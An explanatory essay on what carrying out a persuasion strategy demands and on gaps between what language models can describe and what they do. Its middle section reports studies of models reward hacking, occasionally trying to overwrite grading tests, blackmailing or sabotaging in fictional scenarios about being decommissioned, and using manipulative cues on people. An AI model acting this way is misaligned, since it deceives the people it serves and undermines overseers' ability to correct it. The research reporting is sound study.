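# What it takes to carry out a social strategy: single messages, adaptive conversations, long relationships and institutions

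## Three demands that separate knowing a social strategy from carrying it out

A social strategy is a way of reaching a goal by changing what other people believe, want or do. The term covers both honest and manipulative methods, including advertising, diplomacy, union organising, fraud and asking a neighbour for a favour. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of persuasion by language models, sorts such methods by how they work. Rational persuasion relies on open argument and evidence, manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions, and deception is manipulation that plants false beliefs. These distinctions matter a great deal for ethics but little for difficulty, since writing an honest letter is about as hard as writing a dishonest one. Difficulty depends on a strategy's execution demands, which are what carrying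 it out requires beyond being able to describe it.

### One library, four strategies

Suppose a resident wants her town council to fund a library. She could send the council one letter. She could meet a councillor who thinks libraries are obsolete and try to change his mind. She could spend a year earning the trust of the official who drafts the budget. Or she could try to win support for the plan from a majority of the council, its staff and the local press. A handbook could describe all four approaches in a few pages.

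The letter is a static message, meaning that she fixes its wording before the recipient responds. She can revise it at leisure, show it to a friend, or throw it away and start again before she posts it, and after that she has nothing more to do.

Talking to the councillor requires live feedback, meaning information that arrives while the strategy is under way and can change the next step. She has prepared a speech on literacy, but he turns out to be worried about heating bills. If she carries on about literacy, she has wasted the meeting. If she were instead reading a timed statement at a public hearing, she might see him frown at the word "books", but the frown would not be live feedback because she could not change what she said next. How much a strategy needs live feedback depends on what she would lose by ignoring it. Theorists measure this with the adaptivity gap, which is the best result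 achievable with feedback divided by the best result achievable with a plan fixed in advance.

The year with the official adds a long horizon, which means that many steps, or a long time, separate an action from the result by which she can judge it. In March she brings him a careful summary of what neighbouring towns spend. In June she forgets to return a call, and in October she thanks him in public. He gives her feedback all year by smiling, replying and asking for more figures, but she doesn't learn whether the draft budget has a line for the library until February. Even then, she can't tell from the budget whether the summary helped, the missed call hurt or the thanks made any difference.

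Winning over the whole council requires coordination, which is getting several people to take actions that succeed only in combination. If the council has seven members, she needs four votes for the library, and three would get her no part of it. Coordination is harder when people wait for one another. The fourth councillor might vote yes only if the newspaper is friendly, the editor might run the story only if council staff confirm the costs, and the staff might not check the costs until a majority looks likely. She could fail even if every one of these people were persuadable. Involving many people does not by itself create this demand, since if she wanted seven small donations, each would be useful without the others.

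The four strategies are better compared on three separate scales than ranked by difficulty, even though they were presented from easiest to hardest. The scales are how many people must act, how much each step depends on feedback, and how long the strategy takes. Other strategies from the same town show that a strategy can be high on one scale and low on another. An open letter urging residents to pack a budget meeting needs many people to act at once but hardly any feedback, because the resident writes it before anyone answers. When she haggles over second-hand shelving, every offer has to fit the last counter-offer, but there is one seller and the haggling is over in ten minutes. A weekly newspaper column praising libraries may take years to shift local opinion, with few readers ever writing back.

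| Strategy | Live feedback | Horizon | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter to the council | Low | Short | Low |
| Talk with a sceptical councillor | High | Short | Low |
| A year with the budget official | High | Long | Low |
| Majority, staff and press together | High | Long | High |
| Open letter calling a crowd to one meeting | Low | Short | High |
| Haggle over shelving | High | Short | Low |
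| Weekly column | Low | Long | Low |

These ratings are rough, and they depend on both the strategy and its goal. The same column would need coordination if it were meant to get every reader to the polls on one day. But if the scales are separate, success at one demand is weak evidence about the others. Someone who wins over sceptics in ten-minute conversations has shown that she can use live feedback, but not that she could keep an official's trust for a year.

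### Knowing that and knowing how

Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) is the classic treatment of the gap between describing how to do something and doing it. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them correctly, but may still play stupidly.

Ryle concluded that the ability to apply truths cannot consist in possessing more truths. He considered the reply that the opponent had the maxims by heart but did not bring the right one to mind at the right moment. Ryle answered that even if it did come to mind, the opponent might not see that it fitted the position, or might not see how to apply it. If he were given a further maxim about when and how to use the first, he would need to apply that one too, and so on without end. The resident has the same problem if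 her handbook tells her to answer the councillor's real objection, because she still has to notice which of his objections is the real one. Ryle's examples of knowing how include cooking omelettes and persuading juries.

Descriptive knowledge here means knowledge that someone can state in words, such as what a strategy is, when it works and what its steps are. It is close to what Gilbert Ryle called "knowing that". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he used that term for considering recipes or other instructions in order to guide one's actions, and "knowing how" for the ability to act intelligently without considering such instructions.

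Philosophers still dispute whether these are two kinds of knowledge. Intellectualists hold that knowing how to do something is itself a way of knowing a truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates an objection with a swimming lesson. An instructor points at a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner that this is a way in which the beginner could swim too. The beginner believes it and so knows a truth about how to swim, but still can't swim. Intellectualists commonly respond that the beginner grasps the truth by observation and lacks a practical grasp of it. Critics complain that "practical grasp" is obscure, or that it is just knowing how under another name. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to defend the idea by comparing it to a computer program. On her account, grasping a task practically means breaking it down into instructions that one can already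 execute.

What follows doesn't depend on which camp is right, because both agree that someone can have a correct description and still be unable to perform, like the beginner who drowns, and that one has to look at the performance to find out. Pavese's proposal is still useful because it suggests that a description can be enough when it breaks the task down into things the reader can already do. "Ask what worries him, then answer that" is good advice for a resident who can already read people and argue about heating bills, but nearly useless to someone who can do neither.

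Ryle also thought that people could have a skill before they could describe it, since a sharp pupil may argue well without having heard of formal logic. Both kinds of mismatch between skill and description occur in machines.

### What a model gets from reading and what it gets from practice

Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict text, mostly written by people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. To predict a negotiation transcript or the next chapter of a political memoir, a model has to learn a good deal about how people influence one another. Jones and Bergen point out that a model's training text contains more instruction on persuasion techniques than any one person encounters.

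In reinforcement learning, by contrast, developers let the model act, reward it according to the results, and adjust it so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. This adjusts the model's policy, the rule that picks the next action from the history of everything seen so far. A letter is the trivial case, because the councillor's replies never enter that history. A good conversation needs a policy that picks different actions for different replies. When a strategy takes a long time to play out, it is hard to tell which of many actions earned the reward, and when it needs coordination, the reward may stay at zero until several other people have acted.

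A language model fresh from pretraining already has a policy in this thin sense, since it picks the next words based on the words so far. But it learned that policy from text that its predictions could not affect. If it predicted that a negotiator would make a threat and the transcript had her make a joke, the transcript continued from the joke, so the model was not trained on what the threat would have led to.

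A program can learn to play Go by playing against itself in a simulator, without reading anything. Its moves change the board, every game ends in a win or a loss, and it can play millions of games. A language model has read a great deal about social life, but reading doesn't give it this kind of practice. No existing simulator reproduces a town council as faithfully as a simulated board reproduces Go.

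This contrast slightly oversimplifies the systems people use, which are trained further after pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics and code where correctness matters. A finished assistant has therefore had practice, some of it at pleasing people, but pleasing a rater with a reply is still quite different from getting a budget official to change his mind by February.

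Jones and Bergen give three possible reasons for a model producing persuasive text: its pretraining data included examples, developers rewarded it directly for persuading, or the prompt instructs it to persuade and it has learned what usually follows such instructions. A persuasive reply looks the same in all three cases.

### Describing a strategy, carrying it out, doing it unasked

The statement that an AI system "can manipulate people" often combines three claims: that the system can describe a manipulative strategy, that it can carry the strategy out when asked, and that it would do so unasked. The evidence for each claim is different, and the focus here is mainly on the second.

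In at least some cases, a model's description of a strategy is a poor guide to whether it will carry it out. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models in a Hotelling market, a textbook game in which rival sellers choose positions along a line of customers, and scored separately whether a model described the right strategy and whether it then acted on it. GPT-4.1-mini described the strategy correctly in roughly 19 to 33% of cases, depending on the condition, but across 135 judgments it turned a correct description into a correct action only once. GPT-5-mini did better, acting correctly in 7 to 26% of cases. Under one condition, its rates of correct description and correct action were both 25.9%, though the results still list a gap of 14.8%, presumably because the tasks it described correctly were not all ones it played correctly. The experiment shows that a model can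 describe a strategy correctly without acting on it, but both models are small and well behind current systems, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap is today.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the same phenomenon the "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes out a correct algorithm but fails to execute it step by step. For algorithms, this is easy to fix by running the code in an external interpreter, but no interpreter can carry out a social strategy such as "win the official's trust". Written guidance for AI agents has a similar weakness. *Think with Skills* (2026) compares such guidance to the facts memorised by a medical student, who still needs clinical practice to learn to treat patients. It also reports that the benefit of expert-written guidance varies widely from task to task.

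Showing that a model would use a social strategy unasked takes separate evidence from showing that it can use one when asked. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro talk with people about public policy, finance and health, in studies with 10,101 participants. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, in pursuit of a hidden goal. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but did not direct it to use the cues, and told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, cues appeared in 30.3% of replies with explicit instruction and 8.8% without it. The lower figure measures how often the model used manipulative cues when it was asked to persuade but not told to use them, so it is not quite a measure of what a model does unasked.

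The same study gives a reason not to treat frequent manipulation as a sign of skill. One version of the model produced more than three times as many manipulative cues as the other, but their effects on people did not differ significantly on public policy. On that topic, both versions moved people more than static information cards did on most measures.

Regulators have adopted a similar division. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, lists the capability to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive" separately from the tendency to use capabilities harmfully. Its definition of harmful manipulation singles out multi-turn interactions, which involve live feedback. Its list of capabilities has a separate entry for long-horizon planning but none for getting groups of people to act together, although the list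 is explicitly open-ended.

### Why it matters whether reading is enough

If descriptive knowledge were enough to carry out a given strategy, models would gain that ability from ordinary pretraining, whether or not any developer wanted it. When a strategy also takes practice, someone has to find people to practice with, collect their reactions and pay for the work. A company can choose not to do this, and outsiders have some chance of noticing if it does.

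Beth Barnes raised the concern early, in a 2021 essay on risks from AI persuasion, a year after Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about persuasion tools. She thought persuasion suited machine learning unusually well because practice would be cheap. A developer with $100 million could pay people $20 an hour to chat with a system and report their opinions afterwards, enough for about 30 million ten-minute conversations. She also thought that learning to persuade in conversations of minutes or hours would be much easier than learning to act in the world over days to years, even if the reward depended on what people thought several days later. Persuasive systems might therefore appear well before systems capable of long-range strategic planning.

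Barnes doubted her own case, partly because evolution should have left people hard for untrusted strangers to manipulate and political canvassing seems to have very small effects. The reward signal is easy to collect, but what people report just after a chat may not last or be what they really believe. She gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would become possible at least a year before long-range planning. By "highly competent" she meant that someone warned about possible lies would, about half the time, come away trusting the system above other sources for the next few days. She gave 30% each for an AI companion or an AI assistant that gains influence through prolonged use, and called all these numbers very made-up.

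The slower routes are the more likely ones. Barnes thought the main limit on existing persuasion was the supply of personal attention, and a companion can supply that for months. But the 30 million conversations in her calculation last ten minutes each. Her case depends on skill acquired over minutes adding up to influence over months, and the low cost of short conversations does not show that it would.

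## How descriptions become behaviour in a language model, and where the step fails

For some social strategies, learning to predict text is nearly the same as practising the activity. If a model's pretraining text includes a letter asking a council to fund a library, then to predict it well the model has to produce, at each point, a word that a competent letter writer might put next. A program can then make the model write its own letter just by feeding each predicted word back in as input. Because the training text contained finished letters, the model doesn't have to turn a description of letter writing into a letter.

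In pretraining, a language model practises the written parts of a social strategy directly and learns the rest from descriptions. Predicting the text of a lobbying handbook gives it practice at writing handbooks, not at lobbying. Predicting a political memoir gives it practice at describing how someone won an official's trust, probably with most of the unreturned phone calls left out. Transcripts are closer to real negotiation, since predicting them teaches a model what negotiators tend to say after a given offer, but not where its own reply would have led.

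### Turning a description into an action

A model can still act on what it has learned from descriptions. The easiest way to get it to do so is to put the description in the prompt. Training text contains many requests followed by text that fulfils them, and developers usually add more such examples after pretraining. An instruction to open a letter with the council's own figures therefore makes a letter that does so the most likely continuation. Instructing a model to use a named persuasion technique relies on the same mechanism.

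The model can also write the description itself. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and that reasoning becomes part of the input from which it picks the action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested how much the reasoning matters. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, a maze drawn in text in which it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They then took the reasoning from one decision and pasted it after the prompt for another, in which the model had made a different move. The model now gave the move that had originally followed the pasted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where they cut off the reasoning, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made from that prompt.

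Inserting one sentence that declared the runner-up move correct switched the model's choice every time if the model had at that point given its original choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases if that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. Editing the model's internal activations just before it answered had much less effect, at least with the edits the researchers tried.

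Finally, developers can train the model further on documents that contain the description, so that the prompt no longer has to include it. This is the closest equivalent to learning from a book, and researchers at Anthropic have tried it with two kinds of misbehaviour.

### Documents that changed what a model did

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the request. They used a model to write two large sets of fictional documents, one in which Claude, Anthropic's model, habitually hacked its rewards and one in which it never did. Both sets used similar vocabulary to discuss reward hacking, and neither contained demonstrations of it. The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited cheating.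 One task was to write a highly persuasive phone review, where a model could cheat by exaggerating the features and playing down reported problems.

The largest model in the main series hacked in 4.7% of its responses before this training. The rate rose to 9.1% after training on documents in which Claude hacks and fell to 3.5% after training on documents in which it does not. For a model from Anthropic's smaller Haiku line, the figures were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. However, one model in the series did not hack more after training on the hacking documents, and the smallest did not hack less after training on the others.

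Later training of the kind that commercial assistants go through removed much of the effect, including nearly all of the added deception, and stopped the rare attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code. Milder effects sometimes remained, but were much weaker. The researchers call the work preliminary, and it used a very large amount of text on a single theme. The two sets contained 92 million and 150 million tokens, or word fragments, and the models went through them three times.

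In a larger project at Anthropic, described in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to improve behaviour in the same way. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model acting as an autonomous agent can get its way by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. In one, the model reads company emails showing that it is due to be decommissioned and that the man responsible is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests.

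Training the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant refusing very similar temptations reduced its rate of misconduct only to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant was more likely to reason aloud about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and expanding that set to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. A set of just 3 million tokens worked as well as the expanded set, although the assistant in it only advised users who faced dilemmas and faced none itself.

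The advice result bears most directly on descriptive knowledge, because advice describes what to do. Training a model to give good advice about dilemmas changed how it acted in them, even though it then had tools that the advice conversations lacked. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

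Plain documents also worked in another experiment, where texts about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, perhaps because that training encouraged the same behaviour, whereas ordinary training worked against the documents that portrayed Claude as a cheat.

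Kutasov and colleagues also offer an explanation for the blackmail. Claude's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of chat. They think that in an unfamiliar setting the model therefore fell back on pretraining and continued the prompt as a dramatic story about an AI, like the many in science fiction that end badly. Consistent with this, a model misbehaved more in a related sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, stories about a coercive social strategy led the model to use it without anyone asking it to. They admit that they do not fully understand why documents work better than chat for teaching the constitution, and they tested mainly mid-sized and small models. Some gap also remained between reciting a view and holding it, since even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when they asked what Claude thinks and when they asked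 what it thinks itself.

Both projects changed how often a model did something it could already do. A model that misbehaves in 22% of cases already behaves well in the other 78%, and any model that can write an honest phone review can write an exaggerated one. A book on honesty might stop the library campaigner from padding her figures, but it would not teach her to read a councillor's face. These experiments are good evidence that descriptions can change a model's tendencies, but much weaker evidence that they can teach it a skill it lacks.

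### Right calculation, wrong choice

In other experiments, a model gives the correct description when it is about to act and then does something else, a clear case of the knowing-doing gap. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 27B a set of buttons, each giving random rewards around its own hidden average, and fifty presses to collect as much reward as possible. A player has to weigh pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A standard method, upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger the less often the player has pressed it. The player then presses the button with the highest score. The researchers told the model to write out this method, compute the scores and act on them.

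The model identified the right button in 87% of its written workings, but it then pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. In 58% of them (64% according to the paper's introduction), it made the greedy choice, pressing the highest-scoring button it had already tried. In the rest, it pressed some other button.

Most of this was a failure to try new things. When the researchers arranged for every button to be tried once at the start, the same model performed almost as well as UCB, so it could use the numbers well enough when that did not mean choosing an untested option. Reinforcement learning made smaller Gemma models explore more, especially with an extra reward for pressing an untried button, which raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. After training on records of UCB play, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, performed about as well as UCB, which a model more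 than ten times its size had not done even when given a correct calculation. The training worked whether or not the records included any reasoning.

A model can often fail to act on what it knows without that being its main problem. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a version of the three-button test on Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. When its reasoning was correct, the model pressed the correct button 41.6% of the time, and 50.3% after further training as an agent that reads research papers. But its reasoning was correct in only 13.7% of steps before that training and 16.5% after, so the model usually went wrong at the reasoning stage.

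In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for the same gap in seventeen fast systems. Most were built to choose an agent's next action from a list in a single pass, without writing any reasoning. The researchers took 19,663 situations from household simulations, text games, customer service, web browsing and coding. For each one, they asked the system what to do next and, separately, factual questions such as whether the last action had worked. They also tested GPT-6.1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, for comparison. Among the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

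That figure is less damning than it seems, because those six systems answered every question correctly in 83 to 94% of situations. Most of their errors would have occurred in those situations even if correct reading had no effect on how they acted. Comparing error rates is fairer. The systems acted wrongly in 10 to 21% of situations when they had all the facts right, and in 30 to 38% when they had at least one wrong. Correct reading helped, but many errors remained. In real situations, the questions may also have missed a fact that the decision needed.

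To rule that out, Li and colleagues built 1,200 situations in which the correct action depended only on facts that they also asked the model about. Each situation came with four numbered rules and an instruction to apply the first one whose condition held. TypeSafe AI's commercial system JEV answered nearly all the factual questions correctly, and it always chose the right action when given a list of just the relevant facts. When given the original history of events, with the same facts scattered through it, JEV chose correctly 79% of the time. It often skipped a rule that applied in favour of a later one, or acted on something true but irrelevant, much as Ryle's chess player struggled to apply the maxims he had memorised. When the researchers added JEV's own factual answers to the prompt, its accuracy rose to 97%. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 99% from the history alone, so not every model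 has this problem.

### What reasoning before acting repairs

On the same constructed situations, GPT-6.1 chose correctly 93% of the time and made a different kind of mistake. It had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. In most of the others, it applied a rule whose condition was false. Reasoning had largely fixed the step from facts to choice, and most of the remaining errors came from misreading the facts.

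GPT-6.1 acted correctly in 88% of all situations, against 81% for the best fast system. By the simple count, 85% of its errors came after it had read the situation correctly, but many of these were errors only according to a strict answer key. When Li and colleagues computed the consequences of each move in the three simulated worlds, the action marked wrong was as good as the official one in 34%, 64% and 96% of such cases. Some of the difficulty was real, however, since in 141 situations all fourteen competent fast systems had every fact right and still acted wrongly, and GPT-6.1 chose correctly in only 40% of these.

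The maze experiment gives a rough idea of what changes while a model reasons. Okcu and colleagues trained small decoders to estimate gpt-oss-20b's belief about its position from its internal activations. They also inferred from its choices how much it valued each place. Their belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the model made, both calculated from the decoded belief. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when they forced the model to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

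The model's beliefs were harder to decode accurately after reasoning. In situations held back from training, the decoders identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. The model also usually switched its preferred move without correcting a fact about its surroundings. Across 682 switches, the correctness of its reports about those surroundings changed only 14 times. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

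The size of the improvement is uncertain because it depends on the inferred values. Before reasoning, these values predicted the model's move in new situations only 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The researchers also fitted a separate set of values for the period after reasoning. Still, both October 2026 studies suggest that reasoning helps a model use information it already has.

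### Beliefs about other people

Social strategies depend on information about what other people know and want. Psychologists call the ability to attribute such states to others theory of mind. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that infer a person's state of mind also use that inference. The researchers wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models and had human annotators check them. In one, Mary carries a can of crisps to the supermarket till, and the crisps inside are mouldy. The researchers asked models whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or complain, and, once she has paid, whether that was reasonable. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

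| Model | Knows what the person is aware of | Predicts what the person does | Judges whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 15% on a two-way question is far worse than guessing, which means the model was making the same mistake repeatedly. One of GPT-4o's answers suggests that it was attributing its own knowledge to a character in the story. Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. Told to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would be worried about the snake and call animal control.

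The last three models in the table reason before answering, and they judged behaviour better than the other two. But GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview at both prediction and judgment, and raising the reasoning effort of o1, a model related to o1-preview, increased its prediction score only from 58.8% to 60.2%. Reminding a model of its own earlier answer was more effective. When Gu and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer about the person's awareness back into the prompt, its prediction score rose to 96.9% and its judgment score to 84.1%. GPT-4o's judgment score rose only to 42.2%.

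OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with newer models, and the newest follow-up study, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026), covers only small open models. In that study, Llama-3.1-8B recognised what people were aware of 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. Worked examples raised it to 66.0% but lowered the model's judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the same model had scored 88.1% on awareness and 38.5% on behaviour. The results presumably differ because the two teams questioned or scored the model differently, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight.

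Predicting what Mary will do is still describing her. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested action by putting models in charge of agents in a simulated house, where each agent had private information and could send few messages. It included only tasks that the agents could complete if they all had all the information. On the harder half of the tasks, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average the models correctly answered 45% of questions about what their partners knew. However, the researchers had generated that half largely from examples of tasks that such models fail, and requiring success in all three attempts is a strict standard.

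On the ordinary half, models were sometimes better at completing attempts than at answering questions. Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of its attempts and answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, though OpenAI's o3 completed 12.5% and answered 34.2%. Riemer and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, also report a trained reasoning model that adapted to its partners better than it predicted them. They conclude that neither ability implies the other.

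### From buttons and mazes to people

Most of these tasks involve no other person. They have a known right answer, and in most of them the model picks from a short list. The same kind of failure could still occur with social strategies. If a model can work out which button is right and then press the wrong one, its correct account of how to win over a councillor does not show that it can do so. The small models in the Hotelling market also failed in this way, rarely acting on the strategies they described correctly.

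The percentages do not carry over to social strategies. Pretraining gives a model far more practice at writing to people than at pressing unfamiliar buttons, so the gap could well be smaller for a persuasive letter. It could also be larger where a strategy requires something the training text rarely shows, such as dropping an argument that has gone fairly well to try one that might go better. A failure rate that is harmless in a single choice may also matter more when errors build up over many steps.

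Customer service comes closest to a social setting. Li and colleagues edited one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. JEV and three other strong fast systems answered every factual question about the edited records correctly but switched to the required action in only 22 to 57% of cases. Eikos-27B, the best of the fast systems, switched in 72%.

GPT-6.1 chose the official answer in 71% of the customer-service situations, the lowest score among the six strongest systems, mainly because it wrote back to the customer or checked the records again when the official answer was to go ahead, typically with a change the customer had just confirmed. Li and colleagues had to count this caution as an error because they took the official answers from conversations that ended well. Some customers would welcome another check and others would be annoyed by it,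 and the model cannot distinguish them until they reply.

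## Live feedback and what a plan fixed in advance loses

A reply is useful to a persuader only if it changes what the persuader does next, and the change makes success more likely. The adaptivity gap measures how useful replies could be:

adaptivity gap = OPT(adaptive) / OPT(fixed)

OPT(adaptive) is the best average result achievable with feedback, and OPT(fixed) is the best achievable without it. The gap is the ratio of the first to the second. It is never below 1, because a persuader who sees the replies can ignore them and follow the best fixed plan. A gap of 1 means feedback doesn't help, while at 2 a persuader who can't use feedback will on average do at best half as well as one who can.

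### Three objections and one letter

Suppose the sceptical councillor has one of three objections to the library. He may be worried about heating bills, or about parking, or he may think that nobody borrows books any more. The resident considers the three equally likely. A letter that answers his real objection wins his support with probability 0.90, and a letter that answers one of the others wins it with probability 0.15. (These numbers are invented.)

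Whichever objection she writes about, she has a one in three chance of choosing the right one, so her chance of success is (1/3 × 0.90) + (2/3 × 0.15) = 0.40. If she asks him what worries him and he tells her, she can always answer the right objection, and her chance is 0.90, which is 2.25 times as high.

She could also write a longer letter that answers all three objections. It would probably be less convincing than a short letter on the right subject, since the point he cares about might be on the second page. If it wins his support with probability 0.75, it becomes the best fixed plan, and the gap falls to 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2. Answering every objection makes up for most of the missing feedback, even though she still knows nothing more about him.

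| Plan | Chance of support | Gap if this is the best fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Letter answering one objection | 0.40 | 2.25 |
| Letter answering all three | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Ask first, then answer | 0.90 | (adaptive) |

Volume is a poorer substitute for asking first when there are many possible objections. If there are N equally likely objections and wrong answers have no effect, asking first succeeds N times as often as a letter that answers one objection. A letter that answered twenty objections would be as long as a pamphlet. The ratio grows more slowly with N if wrong answers sometimes work. With the original probabilities, it is 0.90N / (0.90 + 0.15(N − 1)), which is 4 for ten objections and never reaches 6.

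All of this assumes that the councillor says what he thinks and that she understands him. Suppose instead that after talking to him she picks the right objection with probability q. Her chance of success is then 0.15 + 0.75q. This is 0.40 if she guesses (q = 1/3) and 0.75, the same as with the long letter, if q is 0.8. So she should talk to him rather than send the long letter only if she would pick the right objection more than four times in five.

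The adaptivity gap is therefore the most that feedback can add, and a clumsy persuader may gain much less. A model could also interpret the objection correctly and still fail to use it, just as fast customer-service systems read an edited record correctly and then acted as if it were unedited.

### How long a script would have to be

The resident might try to get the benefit of feedback from written material by preparing an answer to everything the councillor could say. Such a script counts as adaptive, since it is a policy written out as a list, but it can be very long. If she speaks six times and each of his replies is one of three kinds, she needs one opening, three possible second messages, nine possible third messages and so on, for a total of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 messages. With ten kinds of reply, she needs 111,111. At one minute per message, the first script would take about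 six hours to write and the second about 77 days of nonstop work.

She can shorten the script by basing each message only on the turn number and his latest reply. She then needs 16 messages for three kinds of reply and 51 for ten. But because this script ignores earlier turns, the fifth message may offer him the heating figures he rejected in the second.

Every version of the script also leaves the person using it to decide which kind of reply he has given. "We can't even keep the swimming pool warm" might be about heating bills or about the swimming pool.

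A language model avoids the problem of length by writing each message when it is needed, using the whole conversation so far, so nobody has to prepare the 111,110 messages that might not come up. But even if it can write a different message for every history, those messages may not be the right ones. A model that gave every councillor the same speech in different words would gain nothing from live feedback.

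### A proved limit for networks

Theorists have proved how large the adaptivity gap can be when the task is choosing whom to approach in a network so that a message spreads as widely as possible. *Adaptive Influence Maximization with Myopic Feedback* (Peng and Chen, 2019) analyses a standard model in which anyone who receives the message gets one chance to pass it along each of their links. Each link has its own fixed probability of success, and what happens on one link does not affect the others.

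A planner can recruit a limited number of people to start spreading the message. With a fixed plan, she chooses them all at the start, whereas with an adaptive policy she chooses one at a time, seeing which of each person's immediate contacts took up the message before she chooses the next. Peng and Chen proved that the best adaptive policy reaches, on average, at most four times as many people as the best fixed plan, whatever the network. They also proved that no bound below e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, holds for every network.

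Peng and Chen's proof turns an adaptive policy into a fixed plan by running the policy against simulated reactions, drawn with the right probabilities, and listing the people it picks. The planner then recruits everyone on that list, regardless of how people really react. To compare the two, Peng and Chen gave each person recruited by the adaptive policy three chances to pass the message to each contact instead of one, which can only increase its reach. Even then, the policy reached at most twice as many people as the list would if its members had two chances each. A second chance at most doubles the list's reach, so with one chance the list reaches at least a quarter as many people as the original policy, which responds to real reactions.

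The bound depends on what the planner sees. In *Better Bounds on the Adaptivity Gap of Influence Maximization under Full-adoption Feedback*, D'Angelo, Poddar and Vinci (2020) assume that she sees the full spread of the message from each recruit before choosing the next. For networks in general, the best upper bound they could prove on the gap was the cube root of the number of people, rounded up, which is 20 for a town of 8,000. The gap may never get that large, but nobody had ruled it out. For some simple kinds of network the bound is a small constant, such as 2.31 for a tree in which every link points towards the root.

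Neither limit carries over to conversation. In the network model, recruiting another person never loses anyone the message has already reached, but in a conversation, a tactless answer can lose a councillor who was nearly persuaded. The links in the model also work independently, so the planner learns nothing about the others from seeing one succeed. In a conversation, the resident can learn from one sentence of the councillor's which of all the possible messages would work.

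The councillor's objections already break the limit of four, since with N objections the gap is N when wrong answers do nothing. Asking him takes a turn, so a fairer comparison might give the fixed plan an extra turn too. The plan could then answer two objections instead of one, and the gap would be N/2, which still exceeds four when there are nine or more objections.

### Conversations compared with single messages

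Nobody can calculate the best possible result with real people, so experimenters compare particular conversations with particular messages. These comparisons mix the effects of interaction and adaptation. Interaction means the person being persuaded takes turns, types replies and perhaps thinks harder as a result. Adaptation means the persuader's next message depends on those replies. A chatbot that waited for each reply and then sent the next paragraph of a prewritten essay would be interactive but not adaptive.

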